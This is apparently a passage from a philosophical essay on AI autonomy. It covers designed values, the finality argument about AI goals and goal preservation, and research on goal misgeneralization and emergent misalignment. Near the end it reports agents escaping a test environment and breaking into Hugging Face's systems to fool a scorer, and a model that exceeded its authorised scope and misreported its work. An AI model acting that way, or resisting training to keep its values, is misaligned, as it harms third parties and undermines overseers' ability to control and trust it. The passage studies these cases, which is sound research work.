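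Mele is undecided about the first premise. The premise matters for machines because Ernie is in much the same position as the robot whose company ran a simulation, saw that it would choose moss, and shipped it for that reason. If the premise is true because Diana planned Ernie's life, then a designer's intention can deprive an agent of autonomy even when the agent meets every other condition for it.

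Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, tries to show that such intentions are irrelevant. He begins with a couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie because their contraception fails. Nobody would think that this accident affects Ernie's responsibility for what he does at thirty. Fischer then changes the parents' intentions. First they want a baby, then they want a particular sort of baby, and finally they conceive him at a certain moment, believing that this will make him perform a certain act thirty years later. Fischer finds that Ernie's responsibility is the same throughout, and sees no reason why it should change if Diana takes the parents' place. In another version, an unconscious robot implants the zygote in Mary because a random number generator showed a 1 rather than a 2. Fischer again finds no difference in Ernie's responsibility if Diana implants the same zygote instead, with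 detailed plans for him.

Fischer admits that one can run the comparison the other way. Someone who starts with Diana's case and feels sure that Ernie is unfree may conclude that John and Mary's son is unfree too. Fischer calls this a "dialectical stalemate" because neither starting point is better justified than the other.

In *Aborting the zygote argument*, Kearns (2011) considers cases where Diana's plan doesn't work in the usual way. She might miscalculate, so that Ernie leads a life quite unlike the one she planned. Or Ernie might discover the plan and either rebel against it or carry it out because he is grateful to her for creating him. Kearns thinks only people who already believed determinism rules out freedom would call Ernie unfree in these cases. He draws a dilemma from this. If Diana's successful planning helps to make Ernie unfree, then determinism alone has not done so, and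 we can learn nothing from his case about ordinary people. If the planning doesn't help to make him unfree, he should seem just as unfree when it goes wrong.

This is an effective reply to an argument about determinism, but it doesn't settle whether a designer's plan can take away autonomy. Kearns says that he need not decide whether Ernie is free. But the grateful Ernie does everything that Diana intended and still seems free, so a match between behaviour and the designer's intention cannot be what troubles people about the original case. Perhaps Diana's secrecy troubles them, but Cyr points out, in answer to a similar suggestion, that ordinary people don't know exactly where their values came from either. If that ignorance removed freedom, hardly anyone would be free.

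In *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, Schlosser thinks that Ernie does differ from ordinary people. A zygote contains very little compared with thirty years of experience, so Diana can't control Ernie's life through the zygote alone. She has to choose one that fits all the circumstances he will meet. Some circumstances merely bring out the character a person already has, as when a man who tends to break promises gets a chance to break one. Others form a person's character in childhood, or transform it later in ways for which the person is partly responsible. Schlosser thinks somebody could arrange all the circumstances of the first sort without affecting a person's freedom. But if somebody arranges all those that form and transform a person's character, so that the person will act as planned, Schlosser intuitively judges that the person is not free.

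If this is right, the garden robot is in a better position than Ernie, since its engineers didn't choose the weather or the soil. A robot that was trained entirely in simulated gardens, each chosen to produce a certain attitude to roses, would be closer to Ernie than any human child is.

But Mele had already described Ernie's unplanned twin, who has the same zygote and meets the same circumstances in a universe without Diana. The twin's zygote fits his circumstances just as exactly, so the only difference is that nobody arranged the fit. The dispute is over whether this difference affects Ernie's freedom. The twins can reconsider the same values for the same reasons and would reach the same conclusions. Unlike his twin, Ernie may well have a complaint against Diana for using him, but it does not follow that he governs himself any less.

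### What ordinary people think of Ernie

The first premise of Mele's argument relies on a shared sense that Ernie is unfree. In *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, Cova tested whether people have that sense. The first of his two main studies included 532 of 705 recruits after checks on attention and comprehension. They read about a goddess called Diane. In one version, she creates a zygote knowing for certain that it will become a man named Bill who, on his thirtieth birthday, will kill his aunt for her money. In another, Bill uses an inheritance to found a homeless shelter. For comparison, some participants read about a Bill whose parents conceived him without the goddess's involvement. Participants rated statements about Bill's responsibility, his blame or praise, and what he deserved on a scale from −3 to 3, and Cova averaged the ratings. For the Bill designed by the goddess,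 88 per cent of the averages were above the midpoint.

The second study had 1,111 participants and a milder act. Bill finds a wallet containing 500 dollars and either keeps or returns it. For the designed Bill, 78 per cent of the averages were above the midpoint. It made no significant difference whether the goddess had created him or only foreseen what he would do. Cova suspected that the presence of a goddess who could have intervened was affecting the answers, so he asked another 255 people about a Bill in a world without one.

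| What Bill does | Responsibility: designed Bill | Responsibility: comparison | Free will: designed Bill | Free will: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills his aunt | 1.90 | 2.73 | 1.60 | 2.72 |
| Founds a shelter | 1.66 | 1.82 | 1.34 | 2.27 |
| Keeps the wallet | 0.85 | 1.25 | 1.98 | 2.51 |
| Returns the wallet | 1.82 | 1.87 | 1.74 | 2.42 |

Design significantly lowered judged responsibility for the bad acts but not for the good ones. Cova had predicted this pattern, and had found a similar one in a pilot study with 391 participants, in which a scientist raises Bill from infancy either to kill or to save a woman. He argues that people hold others responsible for acts that come from their real, deeply held values, and more readily believe that good acts do. When Bill does something bad, his design gives people a reason to doubt that the act came from his real self. The goddess's certainty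 about the outcome mattered much less. In the first study, participants judged the killer about as responsible when she foresaw the murder with a probability of 95 per cent as when she foresaw it for certain.

Cova focused on responsibility and chose not to discuss the free will ratings, which are more relevant to autonomy. Participants rated the designed Bill as acting less of his own free will in all four cases, including the good ones, though still well above the midpoint. Most seem to have thought that being designed reduces a person's freedom without removing it. However, the stories stated that Bill acted on his deeply held values, which may have steered participants towards holding him responsible. They also described him as an ordinary human being, and people might be less generous to a robot. Mele also doubts that untrained people's judgements about such complicated cases are worth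 much.

### Designed or evolved

If a designer's plan does not in itself remove autonomy, engineers might be able to build an autonomous moral agent on purpose. Gudmunsen (2023) argues in *Artificial Moral Agency* that a moral agent must respond to moral reasons and also be autonomous, and that artificial systems normally fail to meet both conditions at once. In his view, designed systems generally lack autonomy, although some types of design might produce it. He thinks the most promising method is to let artificial creatures evolve into moral agents.

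Evolution would reduce the designer's influence on what the creatures valued. But the creatures would still acquire these values before they had any control over them, as the baby does with its desire for company. If Mele is right that compulsion does not require an agent who compels, an evolved creature that could not shed its values would be no more autonomous than a programmed one. Evolution might still help by producing creatures better at revising their values, though an engineer who knew how to build that ability directly would not need evolution.

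Gudmunsen has another reason for wanting machines with a nature of their own. He thinks human beings share biases that they can't correct by consulting one another, and hopes that artificial agents could give them a truly different point of view. For this purpose, the origin of a machine's values does matter, because a machine that got all its moral views from its makers would give them little independent evidence that those views were right. But this only limits what people can learn from the machine's agreement. The machine could still hold those views autonomously, as many people do with views they got from others.

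### Machines made to want to serve

If engineers could give a machine values that were fully its own, they might be tempted to make it want nothing more than to serve people. In 2007 the philosopher Steve Petersen defended doing this, even if the machine mattered morally as a person does, against the common view that it would be a new form of slavery. He argued that a robot that wanted to do the laundry would be doing what it wanted, unlike a slave, who works against her will.

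Critics reply that it would then be permissible to engineer humans who loved doing laundry. Petersen answers that few ethical theories can easily explain why even that would be wrong, and that the available explanations do not apply to robots. For example, one might object that the engineer had diverted a human child from the life she would otherwise have led, but a robot would not otherwise have led any life.

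The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza worry about machines that would cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their makers' benefit. In 2020 they proposed that if people build an AI that deserves as much moral consideration as a human being, they should give it self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those its makers chose. Suppose the garden robot had this moral status and rolled happily into a fire to save a deckchair. It would get what it wanted, but it would be badly wrong about its own worth. Self-respect would correct that mistake. But engineers would install self-respect just as they installed the love of service, so it could not by itself make the robot's values more its own. The freedom to explore other values does more for the robot's autonomy, because it lets the robot reconsider all the values it started with, including self-respect.

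In 2025 the philosopher Adam Bales argued that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. Such an argument doesn't depend on the servants being unhappy, so it isn't enough to answer that they enjoy the work. A difficulty is that no servant existed beforehand whose autonomy the designers could have violated. But people can restrict someone's choices before she exists. If a couple signed a contract binding any future daughter to work in the family shop for life, she would have a complaint when she grew up, even if she liked the shop.

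This comparison works best for a robot that cannot stop wanting to serve. Such a robot is in one respect worse off than the daughter, who could at least wish to be free of the contract. A robot that began with a love of gardening but could come to care about something else would be more like a child raised in a family of gardeners. Her parents may have hoped from the start that she would love gardens, but the love is her own if she still has it after trying other things.

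## Whether a machine can change the final goal it was given

A robot built to care about gardens would have to give up that goal to come to care about something else. Many writers on advanced AI think a rational machine would never do this, even if it could edit itself freely. Totschnig calls their reasoning the finality argument and finds it in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) and in work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If these writers are right, a fully rational machine could not have full autonomy.

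### The finality argument

One premise of the argument is that a rational agent has a well-defined final goal, because without one it would have no basis for choosing one action over another. In artificial agents, this goal is usually expressed as a utility function that assigns a value to every outcome, as in the Gödel machine.

1. A rational agent judges every action it considers by its present final goal.
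2. Replacing that goal is one such action.
3. An agent that replaces its final goal will achieve less of what it now wants, because it will stop pursuing it.
4. So a rational agent will not replace its final goal.

Totschnig also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on predicting results. In this version, only a higher-ranking goal could justify replacing the final goal, and by definition no goal ranks higher.

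Suppose an agent values only paper clips, has ten of them, and could rewrite itself to value only staples. If it switches, it will have only those ten clips.

| Choice | Clips | Staples | Value by the clip standard | Value by the staple standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Switch to staples | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

The agent has to decide whether to switch while it still judges outcomes by the number of clips, and switching would mean 990 fewer clips, even though the agent would rate the result very highly afterward. Similarly, a person might refuse a pill that would make her think secret murders were right, even though she would have no regrets after taking it. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* uses such a pill to make a related point, that changing what someone thinks is right does not change what is right.

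Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The altered agent would work against everything it used to want, so the original agent has a strong reason to guard its goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this "goal-content integrity". He thinks it may matter even more than survival for software, because a program can copy itself, and a copy with the same goal will keep pursuing it.

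Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom says that a rational agent would never change its goal. Suppose a wire merchant dislikes agents obsessed with clips, and promises to have 1,500 clips made elsewhere if the agent truly comes to prefer staples. If switching now yields more clips, the agent should switch. Omohundro mentions an agent that makes itself want revenge and lets its enemies know, so that they leave it alone. Bostrom adds that an agent might delete part of its utility function to save storage space, if that part is unlikely ever to matter.

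In all these exceptions, the agent chooses its new goal on the basis of the old one, which makes them poor examples of full autonomy. Bostrom also describes a more interesting human case, in which somebody who doesn't much like children decides to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. He suggests that such a person may already have wanted to become someone who cares about another person in this way. That may be true of some parents, but others seem to have no earlier goal that fully explains their decision.

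### Does rationality forbid the change?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person is instrumentally rational insofar as she "adopts suitable means to her ends". Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that this does not require anyone to keep an end. On their account, an agent that abandons the goal of making paperclips is never irrational in doing so, because beforehand it has not yet abandoned anything, and afterwards it no longer has the goal it would be failing to serve. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it.

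Southan and colleagues consider the objection that an agent has a reason not to turn itself into something that will later do wrong. They answer that this reason depends on beliefs about right and wrong, which the usual case for goal preservation does not assume the agent has.

Their argument is less convincing about the moment of decision. When the clip agent is about to rewrite itself, it still wants clips and expects the rewrite to result in 990 fewer, so choosing the rewrite looks very much like choosing bad means to an end it still has. Whatever we call that choice, an agent that always takes the action it expects to yield the most clips will not make it. The finality argument therefore holds for such agents, at least if they care about clips made tomorrow as well as today.

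Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, doubts that real machines will be agents of that sort. No machine can have a perfect model of the world, so even one that tries to maximise its utility may take an action that unexpectedly changes its utility function. A machine short of time may settle for a good enough action, or choose a safe option over a risky one with a higher expected value. In some branches of AI, a goal is a state to bring about, such as having *enough* paper clips, rather than a quantity to increase for ever.

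Dennis is right that machines could end up with new goals in these ways. But a machine that alters its goal through a mistaken prediction has not governed itself, because it did not decide to make the change. An agent that has finished making clips is at least free to do something else, though Dennis notes that there is no widely accepted method for such systems to acquire new goals.

Dennis also doubts that full autonomy requires a changeable utility function. She imagines a machine whose highest goal is to serve humanity and which makes paper clips until people have enough, then turns to something more useful. Many people would call this machine fully autonomous, but in the sense used here its autonomy is only operational, because its highest goal stays fixed. Still, "serve humanity" is so vague that a machine working out what it requires might in effect be choosing its own principles.

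### What counts as a paper clip

Totschnig builds his reply on this uncertainty. He thinks the finality argument wrongly separates what an agent wants from what it believes, as if the agent could learn anything about the world and still want the same thing. An agent has to understand its goal in terms of its beliefs about the world, so when those beliefs change, the meaning of the goal may change too.

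In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) asks whether staples count as paper clips, or C-clamps, or clips 20 nanometres long. He then imagines an agent built to make paper clips and powerful enough to turn all the world's paper, and everybody who might use it, into little bent wires. Nobody could clip paper with them, so perhaps they would not be paper clips. An agent that reached this conclusion would leave people alone, even though the wording of its goal had not changed.

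Engineers might try to prevent such questions by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes. Petersen allows that this might work for very simple goals. Totschnig disagrees, because technical terms depend on other terms and ultimately on scientific theories, which can turn out to be wrong. Suppose someone today received an old instruction to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. She could take the word in its original sense and conclude that she cannot carry out the instruction. Or she could ask what whoever wrote it would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry. Totschnig compares this choice with disputes about how to read a constitution.

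He adds that people cannot foresee how a machine far more intelligent than they are will picture the world, so they cannot foresee how it will interpret their words. He concludes that reinterpreting a goal is, for all practical purposes, full autonomy.

This conclusion is too quick, because an unpredictable result need not be a choice. Suppose the company tells its garden robot to protect native plants. The robot learns that the bluebells under the apple tree are a Spanish species and digs them up. The owners are astonished, but the robot has only found out what its goal required. The person with the phlogiston is also still trying to follow her instruction, since both of the readings Totschnig offers her refer to what its authors thought or would have thought. Bostrom, whom Totschnig quotes, accepts that a machine's picture of the world might change radically, but he hopes that its final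 value would stay essentially the same while the machine came to understand it better.

Petersen offers a way to defend Totschnig here. He starts with a puzzle he calls Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume. If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, the reason seems to appeal to some further standard, which must already have been the agent's real final goal. If the agent has no reason, the change is arbitrary. Yet people do seem to improve their final goals. Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's story, comes to value warm cheer above money, and readers think he is better for it. One could say that he always wanted happiness and has only discovered a better means to it. But "happiness" is so vague that it is hard to distinguish working out what it consists in from choosing what to live for.

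Petersen suggests that an agent can settle such questions by making its beliefs and goals fit together. This standard of coherence can guide a revision, but it is too formal to be a goal itself. For example, if an agent's instructions both require and forbid clips shorter than 20 nanometres, the agent must revise something to be coherent, but the standard doesn't determine what.

The more a goal leaves open, therefore, the closer reinterpreting it comes to choosing one. The goal "make paper clips" leaves open whether useless wires count as paper clips, but it doesn't let a machine pursue justice instead. If the company had told its robot only to make something good of the garden, the robot could have switched from growing roses to growing moss or building a pond while still following its instructions. The finality argument would still hold for that robot, but it would barely help us predict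 what the robot would come to want.

### Knowing that a goal is pointless

Totschnig also argues that a general intelligence, meaning a machine that understands the world broadly, including itself, could abandon even a perfectly precise goal. Such a machine would understand that a goal has force only because it serves some value or principle. If its goal were to make paper clips, it would ask which value that serves and would drop the goal if it found none.

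The goal a machine would adopt instead depends on where values come from. Totschnig considers four possible sources: the objective world, reason, a being's evolution and its own will. He argues that we should expect the machine to change its original goal whichever answer is right. He thinks people change their goals too. Defenders of the finality argument say people do so because evolution left them with competing drives. Totschnig grants that this is sometimes true, but holds that people also change goals because they have come to see the source of value differently.

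Many of his opponents accept the *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom defines as the claim that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A very intelligent machine could have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal. Bostrom draws support from Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire.

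Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong that beliefs alone cannot motivate action. A strong enough desire might outweigh any belief that motivated the agent by itself, or an agent might become extremely intelligent without acquiring such a belief. Even if some moral facts move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still plan brilliantly.

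Totschnig's argument is doubtful where it moves from understanding norms to following them. An anthropologist can understand why a community forbids a food and still eat it at home. A woman may agree that nothing justifies her devotion to a football club and still turn up every Saturday. In the same way, a machine might be able to explain why paper clips are not worth making and still continue to make them.

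Hume's dilemma also applies here. If the machine rejects making paperclips because of a value it already has, that value was governing it and making paperclips was never its final goal. If it has no such value, merely recognising one would have to give it a new motive, which Hume denied could happen. Totschnig could answer that people do acquire motives this way, but that would not show that every intelligent machine must do so.

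Petersen challenges the thesis with the case of Hortense, a character the philosopher Sharon Street adapted from an example of Derek Parfit's. Hortense cares about pain in the normal way, except that she is indifferent to pain she will feel on a future Tuesday. She books painful operations for Tuesdays to save money on anaesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she may need to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Bostrom could call her intelligent but unreasonable. Petersen replies that she changes her goals twice a week, which is poor reasoning about means by Bostrom's own principle of goal-content integrity.

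This is a good objection to the idea that intelligence can go with *any* goal. But it rules out only goals that put an agent in conflict with its later self, so it does not rule out a stable desire for paper clips.

The orthogonality thesis is also weaker than the finality argument, since even if a clever machine *could* have any goal, it might not keep it. Bostrom himself notes that a mind able to modify itself might not stay intelligent for long if it urgently wanted to be stupid. Totschnig makes a modest claim, that a general AI "may very well" change its final goal, and a bolder one, that we can be sure it will not pursue just any goal people give it. The objections count against the bolder claim, but the modest one still holds, because nothing in the idea of intelligence guarantees that a machine will choose its actions by calculating what best serves a fixed goal.

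### Evidence from language models

Segerdahl (2022) wonders whether this debate only replaces one projected human self-image with another, and whether it makes sense to look for the right one at all. Experiments on existing systems at least give the two sides something else to discuss. Language models are an awkward test case because researchers have to infer a model's values from its choices.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, using pairs drawn from 510 outcomes in 30 categories. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1 per cent. A utility function also described the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), this coherence persisted when researchers translated the questions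 into seven languages, reworded them or put unrelated text before them.

Orderly answers to a fixed set of questions appear to support the finality argument's picture of a rational agent, but they may not reflect values that carry over to new questions. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* by varying the outcomes. They turned statements from the earlier study into "ladders" of seven versions each, in which one desirable feature grew steadily stronger. To give an invented example, a ladder might run from a treatment that barely eases a patient's pain to one that cures her. Another language model helped to check the ladders, and 100 of the initial 146 were kept.

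The researchers then compared every version with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder. They asked each question twenty times, half of them with the options in reverse order. A model with coherent values should choose the ladder's statement at least as often each time the desirable feature grows stronger. If it chooses the fourth version over a fixed statement half the time, it should choose the fifth over that same statement at least half the time. Each model produced 3,000 curves, each showing how often it chose the seven versions of a statement over one fixed statement, and the researchers counted how many curves never fell. They tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with and without time to reason before answering.

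| Model | Curves that never fell, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict because a single small dip makes a whole curve fail, so a score of 58.6 per cent does not mean that the model reversed the other 41.4 per cent of its preferences. Still, the scores are low enough to be evidence against these models having one settled set of values. The largest model also scored lower than the middle one, so coherence did not reliably increase with size.

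The finality argument does not apply to a model that has no well-defined final goal, but this does little to support Totschnig, since an agent can have inconsistent preferences without having changed any of them. The effect of reasoning is more interesting, because Petersen thinks agents revise their goals by trying to make them coherent. Yet a model that reasons before each answer may only be applying the same values more carefully. Neither experiment asked models to reconsider a value and then checked whether a new one lasted.

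*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the characters models adopt drift during long conversations and long stretches of independent work. This shows that what guides a model's behaviour is less fixed than the finality argument supposes, but not that the model has reconsidered anything. The paper also describes researchers training models to behave the same way when a prompt changes only in irrelevant ways. If this makes models steadier, part of the explanation will be that people wanted steadier models, rather than that rational agents protect their goals. Some experiments have also found that, in certain circumstances, language models act in ways that would preserve their existing values against further training.

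### What would settle it

A better test would start with several machines that clearly had different final goals, such as clips, staples and sand. Each could edit its goal and predict the consequences, and nobody would reward it for keeping or changing the goal. The researchers would then let all the machines learn a great deal about the world, including the best arguments against their own goals.

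If the finality argument is right, the machines would keep their goals, except in the cases Omohundro and Bostrom allow. It would gain support if the machines could accurately state the arguments against their goals and still made some effort to protect them, especially if the more capable machines did so more reliably.

A change of goal would support Totschnig if the machine correctly predicted that the change would lead it to make far fewer clips, and went ahead anyway for reasons it could explain. The new goal would also have to last, and to guide what the machine did when nobody was asking about it. The evidence would be particularly striking if machines whose original goals concerned clips, staples and sand all moved towards similar goals after learning similar things. If their new goals had nothing to do with what they had learned, drift would be the more likely explanation.

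A test would have to rely more on the machine's later behavior than on its explanation, because a language model is trained on many stories about people who saw the error of their ways and can produce a convincing conversion on request. Defenders of the finality argument would also have to state each machine's final goal in advance. Otherwise, if the clip machine started making staples, they could claim that its final goal had always been to make stationery, and no result could count against them.

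### The machine's own goal, or a late effect of the design

Even a lasting change to a machine's final goal might come from its designers. Suppose the company fits its robot with a timer that switches the robot's final goal from roses to moss after three years. That change is as much the company's doing as the original goal was, because it would have happened whatever the robot learned in the meantime.

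Petersen describes a less clear-cut method, which Bostrom proposed, drawing on work by Daniel Dewey. A machine could be uncertain which utility function is right, weigh the possibilities by a fixed "value criterion", and choose the plan with the highest weighted average. Suppose a robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the view that roses matter and 0.3 to the view that moss does. One plan yields ten roses and no moss, and the other yields two roses and nine patches of moss. The rose plan scores 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the moss plan 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1, so the robot grows roses. New information later lowers the probability for roses to 0.2 and raises the one for moss to 0.8. The rose plan now scores 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the moss plan 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.6, so the robot switches to moss.

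Unlike the robot with the timer, this robot changed its plan because of what it had learned, and an observer would think it had changed its mind about what gardens are for. But it still judges both plans by the criterion it started with. If that criterion is whatever would please the owners, the robot has only learned more about them, and the moss still results from the company's decision that pleasing them is what counts. Hakli and Mäkelä worry about this situation, in which an objective the robot cannot give up guides everything it learns.

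The robot's position would be different if it could also question the criterion. It might notice that pleasing the owners conflicts with something else it has come to care about, such as the frogs in the damp corner by the wall, and decide that the owners matter less than it had assumed. Its engineers would have given it this ability, as parents and teachers give children the ability to question what they have been taught, but they would not have settled the result, which would depend on what the robot found. Another robot might carry out the same review and decide that the owners had been right about roses. Its unchanged goal would then be as much its own as the first robot's concern for frogs.

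## Whether behaviour that no designer intended is a sign of autonomy

A machine can be autonomous while keeping the goal its makers gave it, so doing what they intended doesn't show that it lacks autonomy. On the independence account, doing something they did not intend would show that it has some autonomy, as long as the departure was not a malfunction. AI systems now depart from their makers' intentions often enough for us to check this claim against real cases.

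### The coin at the end of the level

Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earned the learning agent 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

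Langosco and colleagues call the reward used in training the *intended objective*, and the one the agent appears to pursue the *behavioural objective*. An agent's goal "misgeneralises" if, in new surroundings, the agent stays capable but pursues something other than the intended objective.

They also need a way to tell whether an agent is pursuing anything at all, since a ball rolling downhill also ends up in a predictable place. They compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes:

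p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d)

The upper line gives the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward R, averaged over all the candidate rewards and weighted by η, how plausible each candidate was beforehand. The lower line does the same for "devices", which are ways of behaving that don't aim at any reward. If the upper figure is larger on average, the agent counts as goal-directed, and an observer can then work out which goal is most likely. Suppose that "get the coin" and "go right" seemed equally plausible at first, and that an agent would run past a coin within reach 5 per cent of the time if it wanted the coin and 80 per cent of the time if it wanted to go right. After seeing the agent run past one such coin, the observer should put the probability of "go right" at 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05), or about 94 per cent.

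This test for having a goal doesn't mention a designer, so an observer could also apply it to an agent that nobody designed. The designer's intention becomes relevant when someone calls the goal a mistake. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. They say that this is a misgeneralised goal if the agent was meant to collect lines. Training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing by either one could be a mistake only if the designers had intended the other.

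### Whose goal was it to go right?

The CoinRun result weakens the claim that a reward function is the system's own pro-attitude. Hakli and Mäkelä said that every robot must have a built-in pro-attitude, and gave a reward function as an example. But the engineers rewarded the CoinRun agent only for getting coins, and it later ran past the coins. The reward function was a rule for changing the agent during training, and it didn't have to become something the agent favoured. Similarly, a child who gets a sweet for every page of piano practice may come to love music, or sweets, or her teacher's approval, and the rule about sweets doesn't determine which.

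Their argument can survive this if they revise it slightly to claim that training always leaves a robot with *some* pro-attitude that it cannot shed, whether or not anybody chose it. A goal that arose by accident can still be compelled in Mele's sense. The CoinRun agent could not evaluate whether the right-hand end of the level was worth reaching. It is doubtful that a small game-playing network has pro-attitudes at all, but if this one did, it could no more shed this one than it could have shed a pro-attitude towards coins.

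The engineers could also have prevented the accident. When they put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to train agents to find coins anywhere. So the engineers' choice of levels, rather than their intentions, largely determined what the agent would pursue.

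### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Language models provide stranger examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer containing an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. When asked for three philosophical thoughts, it included "Humans should be enslaved by AI," according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). Betley and colleagues called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

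According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the fine-tuned model gave answers of this kind to neutral questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. A model fine-tuned on secure answers to the same requests showed no such change. Neither did a model fine-tuned on the same insecure code after the researchers had rewritten the requests so that users asked for it for teaching purposes, which shows that the code alone did not cause the change. Fine-tuning on only 500 different examples of insecure code had little effect.

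The rate also depends heavily on the model. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) repeated the procedure on an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and found that 6.6 per cent of its coherent answers were misaligned. Betley and colleagues had reported 4.7 per cent for the same model, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model that had learned to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Training on good advice about the same subjects did not have this effect. The effect also appeared when the researchers gave a model higher scores for wrong answers, without showing it examples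 to copy.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for patterns of activity inside the model that grew stronger with fine-tuning, one of which corresponds to what they call a toxic persona. Artificially strengthening this pattern made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did much the same with four open models, then searched a million web documents for the source of the patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this explanation, fine-tuning brought out a character already present in human writing.

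Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the fine-tuned model has switched to an evil persona. They measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning examples in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning. The closer the question, the more evil the answer after fine-tuning, with an average correlation between distance and evil of −0.73. When they kept the content of a dataset but changed its format, for instance by rewriting medical advice as code, the effect fell by about half. A model that is simply told to play an evil character shows no such pattern.

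Other explanations make the change look smaller. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes that fine-tuning only broke the restraints added by earlier training, returning the model to its default behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a loss of ability can look like a change in conduct on the usual measurements. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to undo the damage from insecure code. But in the experiments of *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a similarly quick recovery depended largely on the length of the answers in the training examples.

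None of these explanations involves the model choosing its new behaviour, but people don't choose all their attitudes either. A teenager who has read many books about outlaws may start talking like one. To know whether the attitude is her own, it helps to see what she does with it once she notices where it came from.

### Agents that left their test

The garden company never thought about the ferns, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have had a view on bank robbery as car advice. But in two cases from 2026, the makers wanted the opposite of what happened.

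In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents got out of the closed environment in which the company was testing their hacking skills, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The research organisation METR investigated with help from Redwood Research, and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as set. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but wrongly expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary of the same title that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

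In September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become better at finishing what it started, and OpenAI still has to find out what caused the problems.

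### Error, accident or self-government

Cases like these allow three readings. The system may have made an *error* in carrying out the designer's aim, like a courier who delivers to the wrong Church Street. It may be pursuing an *accidental aim*, one its makers installed without meaning to. Or it may be *governing itself*, meaning that it adopted or kept the aim by its own standards and could give it up.

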